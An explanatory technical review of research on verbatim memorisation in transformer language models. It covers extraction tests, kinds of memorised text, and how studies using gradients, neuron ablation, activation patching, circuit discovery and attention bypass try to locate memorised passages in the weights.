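# Where verbatim memorisation lives in transformer weights, and what memorised texts have in common inside the model

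## What is verbatim memorisation, and what would it mean for it to have a place in the weights?

Verbatim memorisation is the ability of a language model to continue a passage of its training text word for word when given the opening. Typical cases are software licences, Bible verses, famous speeches and chapters of popular novels. Developers train these models only to predict the next word across enormous collections of text, not to store it exactly, but some passages end up stored anyway. Courts and publishers are interested in memorisation because of copyright. It is also useful to researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks, because anyone can check a recited passage against the original. This makes it a good test case for investigating which numbers inside the model produced the passage.

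### How a transformer continues a licence

The MIT License is a short permission notice that programmers paste into their source code. It opens "Permission is hereby granted, free of charge, to any person obtaining a copy". Given this opening, a large language model (nearly always a transformer) that has memorised the licence continues "of this software and associated documentation files", and so on to the end.

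The software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. The model's layers then update the residual stream in turn, each computing a new vector from it and adding the result back. Pythia 12B, an open model used in much of the research on memorisation, has 36 layers.

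A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward part). Attention heads move information between positions. At the word "copy", a head compares a vector computed from the residual stream there with vectors computed at that position and all earlier ones. It turns the matches into proportions that sum to one, then adds information from those positions, mixed in those proportions, to the stream at "copy". The stream there can then carry the information that "Permission" and "free of charge" appeared earlier in the sentence, which distinguishes a licence from a note about a photocopier. The MLP handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by one or two large matrices to obtain the activations of thousands of neurons, then multiplies those by another matrix to produce a vector of the original size. In models with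 three such matrices, engineers call them the gate, up and down projections. On a common reading, an MLP neuron responds to some pattern in its input, such as licence wording just after "copy", and raises the score of particular next tokens, such as "of".

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

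A model's weights are the entries of its matrices. They stay fixed once training ends and are the same for every prompt. The activations, including the residual stream, exist only while the model processes a particular prompt. Whatever allows the model to produce the licence must therefore be in the weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) stresses this point in the context of copyright law. But this narrows down the location very little. A model with 12 billion weights might hold the licence in a few hundred neurons of one layer, or in slight adjustments to almost every matrix, each of which is also used for other text.

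### The extraction test

Researchers detect memorisation from the model's output. They take a passage they know is in the training data, split it into a prefix and a suffix, and give the model the prefix. They then let it generate as many tokens as the suffix has. They use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so that the same prompt gives the same output each time. The passage counts as memorised only if every generated token matches the suffix.

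Researchers have not agreed on how long the prompt and the continuation should be. Cooper and colleagues use 50 tokens for each. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses a 64-token prompt and requires the model to produce the next 48 tokens, or only the last 8 for a set of historical quotations. Other groups use 32 tokens for each.

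The choice of prefix length matters because a longer prefix narrows down which text the model is continuing. Many texts could begin with "Permission is", but few begin with the first dozen words of the MIT License. Cooper and colleagues tried prefixes from 25 to 800 tokens on Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They could extract more of each book in its training data as the prefix grew, but the gains levelled off. The model had memorised most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, yet they could not extract one stretch of about 45,000 characters at any length they tried. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) looked for the shortest prompt that still makes a model reproduce a memorised passage. In the Pythia models and in StarCoder, a family trained on program code, half of the usual 32 tokens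 was often enough.

Suffix length affects strict accuracy, the share of memorised passages whose suffix the model still reproduces exactly. Suppose a change to a model leaves each token of a memorised suffix with a 98% chance of being correct, and errors are independent. The model then reproduces an 8-token suffix about 85% of the time and a 48-token suffix about 38% of the time, even though the damage per token is the same. Strict accuracy is therefore hard to compare between two sets of texts with suffixes of different lengths. Merullo and colleagues also report a looser score, which accepts an output if the number of token edits needed to turn it into the true suffix is at most a quarter of the suffix's length.

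A different refinement replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. For a passage $z$ with a prefix of $a$ tokens and a suffix of $j$ tokens, Cooper and colleagues compute

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_{1:t-1}),$$

the chance that the model, sampling its tokens at random in the ordinary way, produces the whole suffix. They count anything from 0.1% upwards as extraction. That sounds lenient, but a product of fifty probabilities shrinks fast: if every token had a 90% chance, the suffix as a whole would have about 0.5%. As a check, they ran the procedure on books published after the training of the Llama 3.1 models. Nothing came near the threshold apart from some popular quotations and the copyright notice, which is boilerplate that the models had met in many other books.

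A model can reproduce a passage exactly without having memorised it. Stanford AI Lab describes a case in which Pythia 6.9B, prompted with part of a list of medical abbreviations, correctly supplies the names of two liver enzymes. The continuation occurs only once in the training data, which suggests memorisation from a single exposure, but a version of the model saved before training reached that passage produced the same continuation. It had evidently learned enough about enzymes and abbreviation lists to infer the text. Strictly, then, memorisation is a counterfactual claim that the model reproduces the passage and would not have done so without training on it. Testing the second part is impractical for most studies, because the direct method is to train another model without the passage.

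### How much text models recite

In random samples of training text, memorisation rates are mostly low and differ widely between models. Chen and colleagues applied the 32-and-32 test to 20 open models from six families. StarCoder had the highest rate, nearly 10% of sampled sequences. This was up to a hundred times the rate of the first OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI. The rate rose steadily with model size within a family, but a more capable model from a different family did not necessarily have a higher rate.

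Averages like these hide the extremes. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B has memorised about 0.6% of sequences in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it generates a near-perfect copy of the whole book. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for commercial systems from 2025. Plain requests to continue the text recovered 76.8% of the same Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3, although most of the experiments on eleven in-copyright books recovered 10% or less.

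### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

A licence, a list of consecutive numbers and an obscure court opinion can all pass the extraction test, but the model may produce them in different ways. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts memorised passages into three kinds by simple rules. A passage with at least six duplicates in the training data is classed as recitation. Examples include the MIT License, scripture and web-page boilerplate. A passage that repeats a phrase or counts upwards ("181 182 183 184") is classed as reconstruction, because the model could produce it from the pattern without having been trained on that exact text. Everything else is recollection, which covers passages with few copies and no obvious template, often legal or liturgical texts that differ slightly from many similar ones.

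For Pythia 12B, they count about 1.57 million recited sequences, 55,000 reconstructed and 250,000 recollected, or roughly 84%, 3% and 13% of the total. The percentages printed beside those counts are slightly different and don't match them. Recollection grows fastest with scale, and accounts for only 4.5% of memorised sequences in the smallest Pythia model.

Each kind of memorised text plausibly requires the weights to store something different. To continue a numbered list, a model needs a rule for counting and a way to copy the separators, both of which are useful in any document. To continue the MIT License past "copy", it needs information that is useful for little else. It is less clear what recollected text requires. If the model fills in most of a passage from similar ones, as with the liver enzymes, it may store only the few tokens where this passage differs from them.

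Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, in *Guess or Recall?*, trained small image-recognition networks to tell kinds of memorised text apart using the attention patterns of three Pythia models, which show how strongly each token position draws on each earlier one. The networks did poorly with the scheme of recitation, reconstruction and recollection. The worst-recognised category, recollection, reached an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 100) of 64.7. They did much better with two categories, "guess" for passages whose suffix largely follows from the prefix and "recall" for all other memorised text, where the worst score was 89.0. Part of that gap comes from having one category fewer, but after correcting for chance the two-category scheme still scores about 84, against 53 for the three-category one. Recollection was apparently not a separate kind, since its members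 looked like one of the other two.

The categories also stood out in different parts of the model. Guessed text was distinguished by attention in the lower layers, especially around layer 6 of 36, where tokens in the suffix attend to matching tokens in the prefix. Recalled text was distinguished by attention in the top layers to the few tokens immediately before. This evidence is indirect, because it shows where a classifier can tell the categories apart, which may not be where the model does the guessing or recalling. It also leaves out the MLPs entirely. Still, it is a good reason to ask which kind of text the researchers sampled when they make a claim about "memorised text". Chen and colleagues found that code and other text with a strict grammar made up 74% of what Pythia 12B had memorised, but a much smaller share of what the larger OLMo models had memorised.

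### Unlearning and transfer

One way to learn what memorised passages have in common is to remove some and test how well the model still recites the rest. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces chosen content, called the forget set. A researcher might put 500 software licences and web templates in the forget set, adjust the weights until the model can no longer recite them, and then test it on memorised psalms that were not used in the procedure. The psalms are untargeted memorised text, and any change in the model's ability to recite them is called transfer.

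Transfer means little without a check that the model still works on ordinary text, because a model that produces only gibberish also stops reciting memorised text. The usual check is perplexity on ordinary text, which measures how badly the model predicts each next token. Merullo and colleagues measured a perplexity of 19.04 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 before any edit, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 19 equally likely tokens. They compared removal methods at settings that raised perplexity by similar amounts.

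### Four meanings of "shared structure"

If removing a model's memory of licences also weakens its recall of psalms, the model may store its memorised texts together. "Together" could mean at least four things.

In the most literal sense, memorised texts could share a location in the model, meaning that they depend on the same layers, heads or neurons. It would be evidence for this if switching off a small set of components stopped the model from reproducing many unrelated memorised passages but left its ordinary text intact, while switching off other sets of the same size did not have this effect. The strength of the claim depends on the size of the components considered, since two passages may both depend on the MLP of layer 24 but have no neuron in common.

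Memorised texts might instead share a region of the curvature spectrum, which ranks the components of a weight matrix by how sharply the model's error, averaged over many texts, rises when each one changes. The claim is that recitation relies on the low-ranked components. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary by the company where Merullo and colleagues did their work, separates this from the claim about place. Memorised text could occupy a common region of the spectrum whether or not it is stored in a particular layer or head. Evidence for a shared region would be that memorised passages activate the low-ranked components more strongly than ordinary text does, and that deleting those components harms recitation most. The region contains so many components that a licence and a psalm could both depend on it without sharing any.

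Memorised texts might share a direction in the activations, the values a model computes as it runs. The residual stream would then shift the same way whenever the model recites one of them. Researchers look for this shift with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. A probe's success on passages like those in its training set is weak evidence, since it may have learned to recognise code or text that is easy to predict. The evidence is better if a probe trained on licences also picks out recited psalms and rejects psalms the model has not memorised. It would be stronger still if pushing the activations along that direction started or stopped the recitation.

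Finally, passages might share a process, in which the model applies the same series of steps to different stored content. Stanford AI Lab studied the opening sentence of *Harry Potter*, where the Dursleys are "perfectly normal, thank you very much". The researchers replaced individual activations with ones from unrelated prompts and found that "thank" depends on information about the name Dursley in the middle layers, while "much" depends only on "thank" and "very". The model uses a cue in the prefix to start the passage, then relies partly on ordinary knowledge of English to continue it. If similar experiments on licences and psalms found the same pattern, those passages would share a process even if every cue were stored in different weights.

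Any of the four could produce transfer. An edit aimed at licences may alter neurons that psalms also need, delete part of the spectrum that both depend on, shift activations along a direction that later layers use in all recital, or disrupt a step that every recital goes through. Damage that isn't specific to memorisation could also produce transfer, because a slight loss of accuracy on every token is enough to break exact matches over a long suffix, even if it barely changes perplexity. And an edit that removes a whole region of the spectrum would remove both the licence and the psalm if they lay in that region, even if they had nothing else in common.

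The absence of transfer also doesn't show that the model stores its texts separately. BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that learns which individual weights to switch off, can reach its target using only weights that matter to the licences and not the psalms, even if other weights matter to both. The edit may also not have fully removed the licences. When Stanford AI Lab tested three unlearning methods on 90 memorised passages, prompts that were slightly reworded or covered a different span of the passage recovered 10 to 15 more tokens of the supposedly forgotten text. Some of the passage was still in the weights, and the edit had mainly blocked one way of retrieving it.

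## Can a memorised passage be traced to particular layers, attention heads or neurons?

A memorised passage can be traced only partly to particular layers, attention heads or neurons. Researchers can find small sets of components that a model needs to reproduce a given passage, and switching these off impairs reproduction of the passage far more than switching off random sets of the same size. But the same components usually help reproduce some other memorised passages, and different methods locate the components in different places, sometimes within a single model.

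Each method measures something different. Comparing gradients shows which weights a passage is sensitive to. Switching components off shows which ones the model needs to reproduce the passage. Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to trace the information that distinguishes two prompts. Circuit discovery extends patching to the connections between components.

### Comparing gradients

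The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the model's error on a passage would change if that weight moved slightly. One backward pass gives the gradients for every weight at once, so the method takes little compute. A weight with a large gradient doesn't necessarily store anything about the passage, because weights that all text depends on can have large gradients too.

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, applied the method to GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, trained on a public dataset called the Pile. From 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens, they found 442 whose last 50 tokens the model reproduced exactly. They compared these with 12,422 paragraphs where it went wrong within the first 11 tokens. They had already removed paragraphs containing words such as "license", "copyright" and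 "software", which were over-represented in the source. The remaining paragraphs included newsletter sign-up forms, a baseball trademark notice and web-page code.

Gradients were smaller overall for memorised paragraphs, as expected when the model already predicts the text almost perfectly. But the lower layers had a larger share of the total than for other paragraphs, in both the attention heads and the MLPs. Partly memorised paragraphs fell in between. According to the paper's abstract, gradients in the lower layers are also larger in absolute terms, which is a stronger claim, but according to one of its figure captions they are smaller. The score for each component was the largest gradient of any single weight in it, so one extreme weight could determine the result.

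The value matrix of attention head 2 in layer 1, near the bottom of the model, stood out from the other components. A head's value matrix determines what information it copies from the positions it attends to. This head attends mostly to rare tokens. Stoehr and colleagues ranked the 50 tokens of each prefix by how common they are in the corpus and added up the head's attention to each rank just before the model produced the suffix. The correlation between frequency and attention was −0.97.

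The same rare tokens also seemed to matter for recitation. When the researchers replaced the prefix tokens one at a time with random ones, a few replacements caused nearly all the disruption. In one newsletter form, changing the word "email" made the model go wrong 45 tokens earlier, although the word came about 20 tokens before the suffix. The researchers suggest that the model may compute a signature for each paragraph from its rare words and use it to look up the rest. This is plausible, but they calculated the correlation over all their paragraphs, memorised or not, so it describes what the head does on any text. Attending to rare words is also useful for much besides recitation.

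They then tested whether the gradients could guide unlearning. They trained the model to make memorised paragraphs less likely while keeping its predictions on other paragraphs close to the original, changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. After ten steps, this removed more of the memorised text than adjusting every weight did, and it disturbed the model's continuations of other paragraphs less, though it still changed some of them. Adjusting a random 0.1% of weights achieved very little.

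### Switching neurons off

To switch off an MLP neuron, researchers set its activation to zero. The output of an MLP is a sum of contributions from its neurons,

$$o = \sum_i h_i v_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at the current position and $v_i$ is its output vector, a column of the MLP's last matrix. Setting $h_i$ to zero removes $v_i$ from the sum. If the model can then no longer recite a passage, it needed that neuron. To show that the neuron has anything to do with this passage in particular, researchers also have to check what else the model can no longer do.

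It is also hard to check whether a method has found the right neurons, since nobody knows where a model stores its memorised text. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, therefore stored text in neurons they had chosen themselves. They took 156 sentences defining things that became prominent in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, which their older models could not have seen. For each sentence, they chose a random 0.1% or 1% of the neurons across all layers and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorised it. They then tested how many of the chosen neurons each of five localisation methods could find.

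The simplest method, Activations, ranks neurons by the size of their contribution to the sum above. Zero-out switches off one neuron at a time and records how much worse the model predicts the passage. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the activations rise from zero to their actual values. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from network pruning, which shrinks a model by removing unnecessary parts. Both learn a mask over all the neurons together to search for the smallest set that still lets the model produce the passage. Hard Concrete also pushes each mask value towards fully on or fully off.

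The two pruning methods, Hard Concrete and Slimming, ranked highest on all four models. When the sentence was planted in 0.1% of Pythia 6.9B's output vectors and each method could name 0.5% of the neurons, Hard Concrete found 82.3% of the right ones and Slimming found 71.0%. Random guessing would find 0.5%. Chang and colleagues report that this benchmark and a second one, on naturally memorised text, rank all five methods in the same order, but their figures are less consistent below the top two. Activations found 59.5% of the planted neurons in the test above and Integrated Gradients found 39.6%, yet Integrated Gradients did better on the natural text.

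Planting a passage in randomly chosen neurons while freezing the other weights is a useful test, but training doesn't normally confine a passage in this way. A method that finds planted text might still miss text memorised during ordinary training.

For the second benchmark, Chang and colleagues collected 505 passages that each of two Pythia models had memorised and 105 for GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model. Prefixes were 32 tokens long and suffixes 48, and they allowed small errors. For one passage at a time, they switched off the neurons that a method ranked highest in every layer except the lowest. They then measured how many suffix tokens the model still predicted correctly, both for that passage and for all the others. These are the changes in Pythia 6.9B, in percentage points:

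| Method | Neurons switched off | Target passage | Other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 0.1% | −29.2 | −3.8 |
| Hard Concrete | 0.5% | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming | 0.5% | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5% | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Activations | 0.5% | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.5% | −0.2 | −0.2 |

With Hard Concrete, turning off 0.1% of neurons damaged other passages about an eighth as much as the target, and turning off 0.5% damaged them about a quarter as much. The larger set doubled the damage to the target but nearly quadrupled the damage to other passages. Apparently, the neurons that matter most to a passage are the most specific to it, and those ranked lower increasingly serve other passages. Perplexity on random text rose by only about 0.5, which seems too little for general damage to explain a loss of 14.7 points.

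Integrated Gradients appears to be the most precise method in the table mainly because it erases less of the target passage. Hard Concrete with 0.1% of neurons damages the target about as much as Integrated Gradients with 0.5%, and does no more damage elsewhere.

These figures count the tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the true text up to that point, so one mistake doesn't affect its later predictions. A loss of 14.7 points would ruin strict accuracy if it were spread evenly across the passages, but would leave most of them intact if it were concentrated in a few.

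In GPT2-XL the damage was uneven. Switching off the neurons for one mailing address badly affected other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible affected one another in a similar way. Chang and colleagues noticed that some web pages collect famous quotations from several of these works, so the model may have learned them together. The average damage to other passages was also smaller in this model, at 4.8 points, compared with 57.1 points for the target. Chang and colleagues had searched for these passages by hand and chosen a varied set, so the smaller figure may reflect the texts as much as the model.

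Switching off about 300 neurons in GPT2-XL was much more effective at erasing a memorised passage when the neurons were spread over 47 layers than when they were all in one layer. This is good evidence that a passage depends on MLP neurons throughout the model. The only exception was the lowest layer, where switching off neurons erased the target but also badly damaged the other memorised passages, probably because that layer does basic processing that all text requires.

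### Swapping activations and finding circuits

Patching needs two prompts on which the model behaves differently. The researcher runs the model on both, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, that activation carries some of the information that distinguishes the prompts. The test cannot detect anything the prompts have in common, so the choice of prompts largely determines what it can find.

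Stoehr and colleagues also tried patching. They paired each memorised paragraph with a copy in which they had replaced the most disruptive token, and swapped activations between the two at that token. Patching pointed to different components than the gradients had, even though the model and the kind of paragraph were the same.

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, returned to GPT-Neo 125M to look for the connections involved in memorisation. They treated the model as a network where each attention head or MLP is a node and each edge carries one node's output to another's input. A circuit is a small set of edges that accounts for most of a behaviour. The model has over 32,000 edges, too many to patch one by one, so they used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each one. They then looked for the smallest set of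 edges that gave at least 85% of the effect of patching the whole model.

One study tried to separate starting a recitation from continuing it. It collected 4,047 passages from the Wikipedia part of the Pile that the model recites perfectly, then shortened each prefix until the model's output no longer matched the passage. Many of the passages were stubs about athletes. For example, the model might correctly produce "is a South Korean fencer." from the full prefix, but continue with "fencer who" from the shortened one.

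To study how the model starts reciting, they paired this prefix with one about a different athlete, from a passage the model had not memorised, where it did choose the full stop. To study how it continues, they used the same shortened prefix twice, followed once by the memorised next word and once by the word the model preferred. The smallest circuit they accepted for starting had 141 edges, 0.43% of the total. The smallest for continuing had 14, which the researchers themselves found suspiciously few.

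The circuit for starting a memorised passage also worked for continuing one. Patching it cut how often the model produced the correct memorised token from 97% to about 13%, as much as patching the whole model did. But the 14-edge circuit for continuing gave only 41% of the full effect on starting. Lasy and colleagues conclude that starting a recital uses parts of the model that continuing does not need.

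They also tried circuits found on Wikipedia text on other parts of the Pile. Here there was a large difference between stopping recital and restoring it:

- On program code from GitHub, patching to stop recital cut correct memorised tokens from 77.6% to 9.3% with the starting circuit and 10.2% with the continuing one.
- On emails from the energy company Enron, the figure fell from 86.4% to 3.3% and 20.5% respectively.
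- On general web text from Common Crawl, it fell from 90.5% to about 5% with either.
- Patching in the opposite direction, to bring the model back to the memorised text, gained only a few points on code and emails. For the continuing circuit on web text, the paper gives a rise from 5.2% to 23.8% in one place and to 8.15% in another, still far below 90.5%.

The first three results may not show a general switch for recital. The two prompts used to find the continuing circuit differ only in their last word, so the 14 edges might just carry the last word to the output. The model needs that path for any text, so interfering with it would stop recital everywhere. Lasy and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that the patch promotes other tokens without acting on memorisation as such.

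The starting circuit has a related weakness, because its comparison passages end in the right token without being memorised. The circuit may therefore have more to do with choosing a full stop over "who" than with retrieving memorised text.

Random circuits had almost no effect, but both of the identified circuits also depended heavily on the prompt pairs. When the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from the paired prompt, the circuits no longer accounted for the behaviour. This may be because zeros and averages put the model in a state it never normally reaches, or because the circuits are incomplete.

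### Bypassing attention, layer by layer

While Chang and colleagues looked only at MLP neurons, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) tested only attention in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, using two GPT-Neo and four Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion weights. Removing a layer's attention output tends to make a model produce gibberish, so they made every position in one layer attend only to itself. The layer could then no longer bring in information from earlier tokens, but its output stayed in its usual range.

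Bypassing attention in the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B's layers greatly reduced its recital of memorised text and barely affected its scores on standard tests of language and reasoning. Doing the same in early layers left the model unable to write coherent text. The pattern was similar in the Pythia models, although the larger ones kept more of their memorised text. Menta and colleagues conclude that memorisation comes mainly from attention in the deeper layers.

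They support this with a mathematical argument. If the last position in the text already pays a share $\alpha$ of its attention to itself, bypassing attention changes its vector by at most

$$(1+\lVert W\rVert)\,M\,(1-\alpha)$$

plus an error term. $M$ is the largest distance between this position's vector and that of any earlier position, and $W$ is a linear approximation to the layer's MLP. The bypass therefore changes little when a position mostly attends to itself or when the other positions hold similar vectors. If the bypass is one layer earlier, the change passes through another layer, which can multiply it by up to $(1+\lVert W\rVert)(1+\alpha)$.

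This helps explain why early bypasses are more harmful. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the change. The actual change isn't necessarily larger when the limit is higher, so the experiments have to show that it is.

The experiments show that late attention helps the model recite exactly, but they are weaker evidence that late attention is specific to memorisation. Slight damage is enough to break an exact match, but the model may still pick the better of two answers in a multiple-choice test. A fairer comparison would measure how often the bypass changes the model's own continuations of text it has not memorised. If it changed those just as often as memorised passages, the late layers would not be special to recital. Stoehr and colleagues used this control in their unlearning experiment and found side effects.

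### Comparing heads across model families

The research so far relies heavily on GPT-Neo and Pythia, because researchers need to know what a model was trained on. Dentan and colleagues give this as their reason for using Pythia alone. Chen and colleagues test attention heads more broadly, in 18 models from six families, including OpenLLaMA, StarCoder and three generations of OLMo.

They replaced each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measured how much the recited text changed. For each passage, they listed the top 20% of heads by importance. (The printed formula counts the tokens that stay the same, which would rank the heads backwards, but their description makes clear that they meant to count the tokens that change.) To compare two lists, they divided the number of heads on both by the number on at least one. Two random lists would score about 11%.

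Lists from the same domain, such as code or legal text, were very similar, with average scores of 68% in Pythia 12B and 97% in the 32-billion-weight OLMo 3. Lists from different domains scored only 15% and 22%. A score of 15% means that two lists share about a quarter of their heads, when chance would give a fifth, so in Pythia 12B the important heads for one kind of memorised text are almost unrelated to those for another.

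This separation seems to increase with model size. In Pythia, the overlap between domains fell from 46% at 1 billion weights to 15% at 12 billion, and in OLMo 2 it fell from 52% at 1 billion to 21% at 32 billion. Overlap within a domain rose over the same range in both families. A head that seems to be used for all memorised text in a model as small as GPT-Neo 125M might therefore have no equivalent in a large one.

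A few heads did matter in every domain. They made up 1.4% of the heads in the largest OLMo 3, but Pythia 12B had none. Chen and colleagues think these heads may be important to memorisation itself. If so, they would be the best evidence so far that unrelated memorised texts share a location. But the team ranked heads using only memorised passages, so a head that the model needs to produce any coherent text would also rank highly in every domain.

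Two other experiments suggest how different layers might contribute to recall. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the residual stream at the first layer and compared the model's attention with and without it. Later layers partly corrected the disturbance, but less so for memorised text than for other text. Chen and colleagues also converted the residual stream into token probabilities after each layer, as if the model ended there. For both kinds of text, the correct token usually became likely only in the later layers, but its probability there was much higher for memorised text.

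Chen and colleagues propose that early layers identify what to retrieve and later layers turn it into words. This fits the finding that widely shared heads are concentrated in the early-to-middle layers of both Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 13B. However, OLMo 2 has a second group of shared heads in later layers, where they become increasingly rare in Pythia. The distribution of importance over layers is similar for models in the same family, whatever their size, but less similar between families. Memorisation may therefore not be laid out the same way in all language models.

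### Why the answers disagree

Stoehr and colleagues point to the lower layers, Menta and colleagues to the upper ones, and Chang and colleagues to neurons spread through nearly all of them. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because some of the methods could not have given a different answer. Bypassing attention in an early layer ruins all of the model's output, so this test can link memorisation only to late layers, where the model still works after the bypass. Gradients don't have this limitation, since they measure the effect of changes too small to break the model.

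The findings also depend on which components a study tests. Chang and colleagues did not test attention heads, and Menta and colleagues did not test individual neurons, so neither study could have shown that those components were important. A passage can easily depend on a head in layer 1, MLP neurons in forty other layers, and attention in late layers to the last few words. No existing experiment has measured all of these on the same passages in the same model.

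Some of the difference must come from the texts. Lasy and colleagues used short Wikipedia entries built on a template, so much of the suffix is easy to guess. Stoehr and colleagues removed licences, which make up much of what models memorise. In large models, the important heads for code and prose barely overlap, so two groups could use the same method on the same model and still disagree because one sampled more code.

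Studies differ on whether memorised text is robust. Stoehr and colleagues found that replacing a random prefix token disrupts memorised continuations less, on average, than other continuations. Chen and colleagues found memorised text more sensitive to noise. One explanation is that a prefix contains many clues to which passage it comes from, so the model can do without most single words, while noise at every position degrades all the clues together. That would also explain why replacing the word "email" was so damaging, if nothing else in the prefix gave the same clue.

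### Why a successful edit does not show where text is stored

Stoehr and colleagues removed memorised paragraphs by changing 0.1% of the weights, but this does not show that the paragraphs were stored in those weights. Reciting the MIT License requires a series of steps, and breaking any of them is enough to stop the recitation. If an edit stops an early attention head from passing on the word "Permission", the model may never begin the licence, even if every neuron that supplies its wording is intact. If edits often work this way, reworded prompts should recover text after unlearning, as Stanford AI Lab found earlier.

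Training can also suppress a passage by adding something new rather than erasing the text. For example, the adjusted weights might raise the probability of a wrong first word, which would stop the model from reciting the rest. Stoehr and colleagues chose the weights with the largest gradients for their unlearning objective and then optimised that same objective. Changing these weights worked and changing random ones did not, which shows that some weights are more efficient to change than others. But a weight can be efficient to change without storing the text.

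For this reason, Chang and colleagues switched neurons off instead of retraining them. They cite *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Peter Hase and colleagues, 2023), which argued that success at editing a model's knowledge is unrelated to success at locating it. Setting activations to zero leaves much less room to create new behaviour, but it can only show that the model depends on a neuron, not that the neuron stores the passage. GPT2-XL, for example, depends on its lowest layer for nearly everything.

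A failed edit is also inconclusive. If two neurons do the same job, switching off only one changes little, so a researcher testing them separately would dismiss both. This may be part of why Zero-out, which tests neurons one at a time, did worse than methods that consider them together.

The planted sentences could be used to test directly whether a model can be made to forget a text by changing weights that never stored it. A researcher would train a sentence into a known set of neurons, freeze those neurons, and try to make the model forget the sentence by adjusting other weights.

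## Are memorised passages stored separately from general language ability?

Models trained in the usual way store memorised passages partly, but not entirely, in the weights they use for general language. Some researchers have argued that certain weights do little except hold memorised text, so anyone who finds them can delete the text and leave the rest of the model intact. Stoehr and colleagues' attention head for rare words and Chang and colleagues' small sets of neurons seem to support this view. Others have argued that the model stores only a few cues for each passage and reconstructs the rest using features it learned for ordinary language, so deleting the passage would damage those features.

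### Two copies of a model that differ by a few passages

Most studies examine text that a model happened to memorise, so they cannot compare the model with a version that had not seen the text. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) set up this comparison in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They made two copies of a partly trained Pythia model and continued training both on the same data in the same order, except that they inserted a new passage at regular intervals into the data for one copy, the treatment model. The other copy, the control model, never saw the passage. The *Harry Potter* experiments by Stanford AI Lab described earlier belong to the same project.

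The new passages were 100 texts of 256 tokens each, published after Pythia's training data cutoff. They included news stories, Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and code in recently released programming languages. Huang and colleagues also made a version of each passage with its tokens in random order. They scored a model by the longest stretch it could reproduce from any prompt of 8 to 64 tokens taken from the passage.

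One exposure was not enough for the model to memorise a passage. When a passage appeared in a single batch of 128 sequences, the 6.9-billion-weight model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of it, or 5 if the passage was shuffled. It reproduced fewer tokens when batches were larger, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. In that training data, 94% of the sequences the model had memorised appeared at least once per 5 million examples, or about 20 times in the whole dataset. Huang and colleagues read the remaining 6% and found that over half were templates where the prompt had already supplied the parts that vary. The rest were number patterns, combinations of frequent phrases, or near-copies of more common text.

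They don't give a minimum number of repetitions, which presumably depends on the model and the text. They next found that a 2.8-billion-weight model memorised more after 20 appearances of each passage than a 160-million-weight model did after 40. They also took copies saved after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps of the original training and trained them all further on the same data at the same learning rate. The later copies memorised longer stretches. This makes sense if recital draws on general ability, because a model that already predicts English well has less to learn from each new English passage.

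### Is random text harder to memorise?

On average, shuffled passages were harder to memorise than the originals for every model except the 2.8-billion-weight one saved after 10,000 steps. This also suggests that knowing the language helps. But copies saved later in training also memorised longer stretches of shuffled text, where grammar doesn't help. Huang and colleagues suggest that models may learn a general way to store arbitrary strings from text such as web addresses and identification codes.

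Álvarez Lucendo (2026), in *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis from Delft, reports the opposite result: models can memorise random token strings faster than natural text. The thesis explains this by how hard it is to identify a string from its prefix. A token $x_t$ is easy to memorise if a small set of earlier tokens $C_t$ settles what it must be,

$$H(x_t \mid C_t) = 0,$$

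where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains once those earlier tokens are known. Random strings drawn from a large vocabulary rarely have the same token in the same place, so a single token may be enough to tell them apart. A hundred stories that open "Once upon a time" need a longer prefix.

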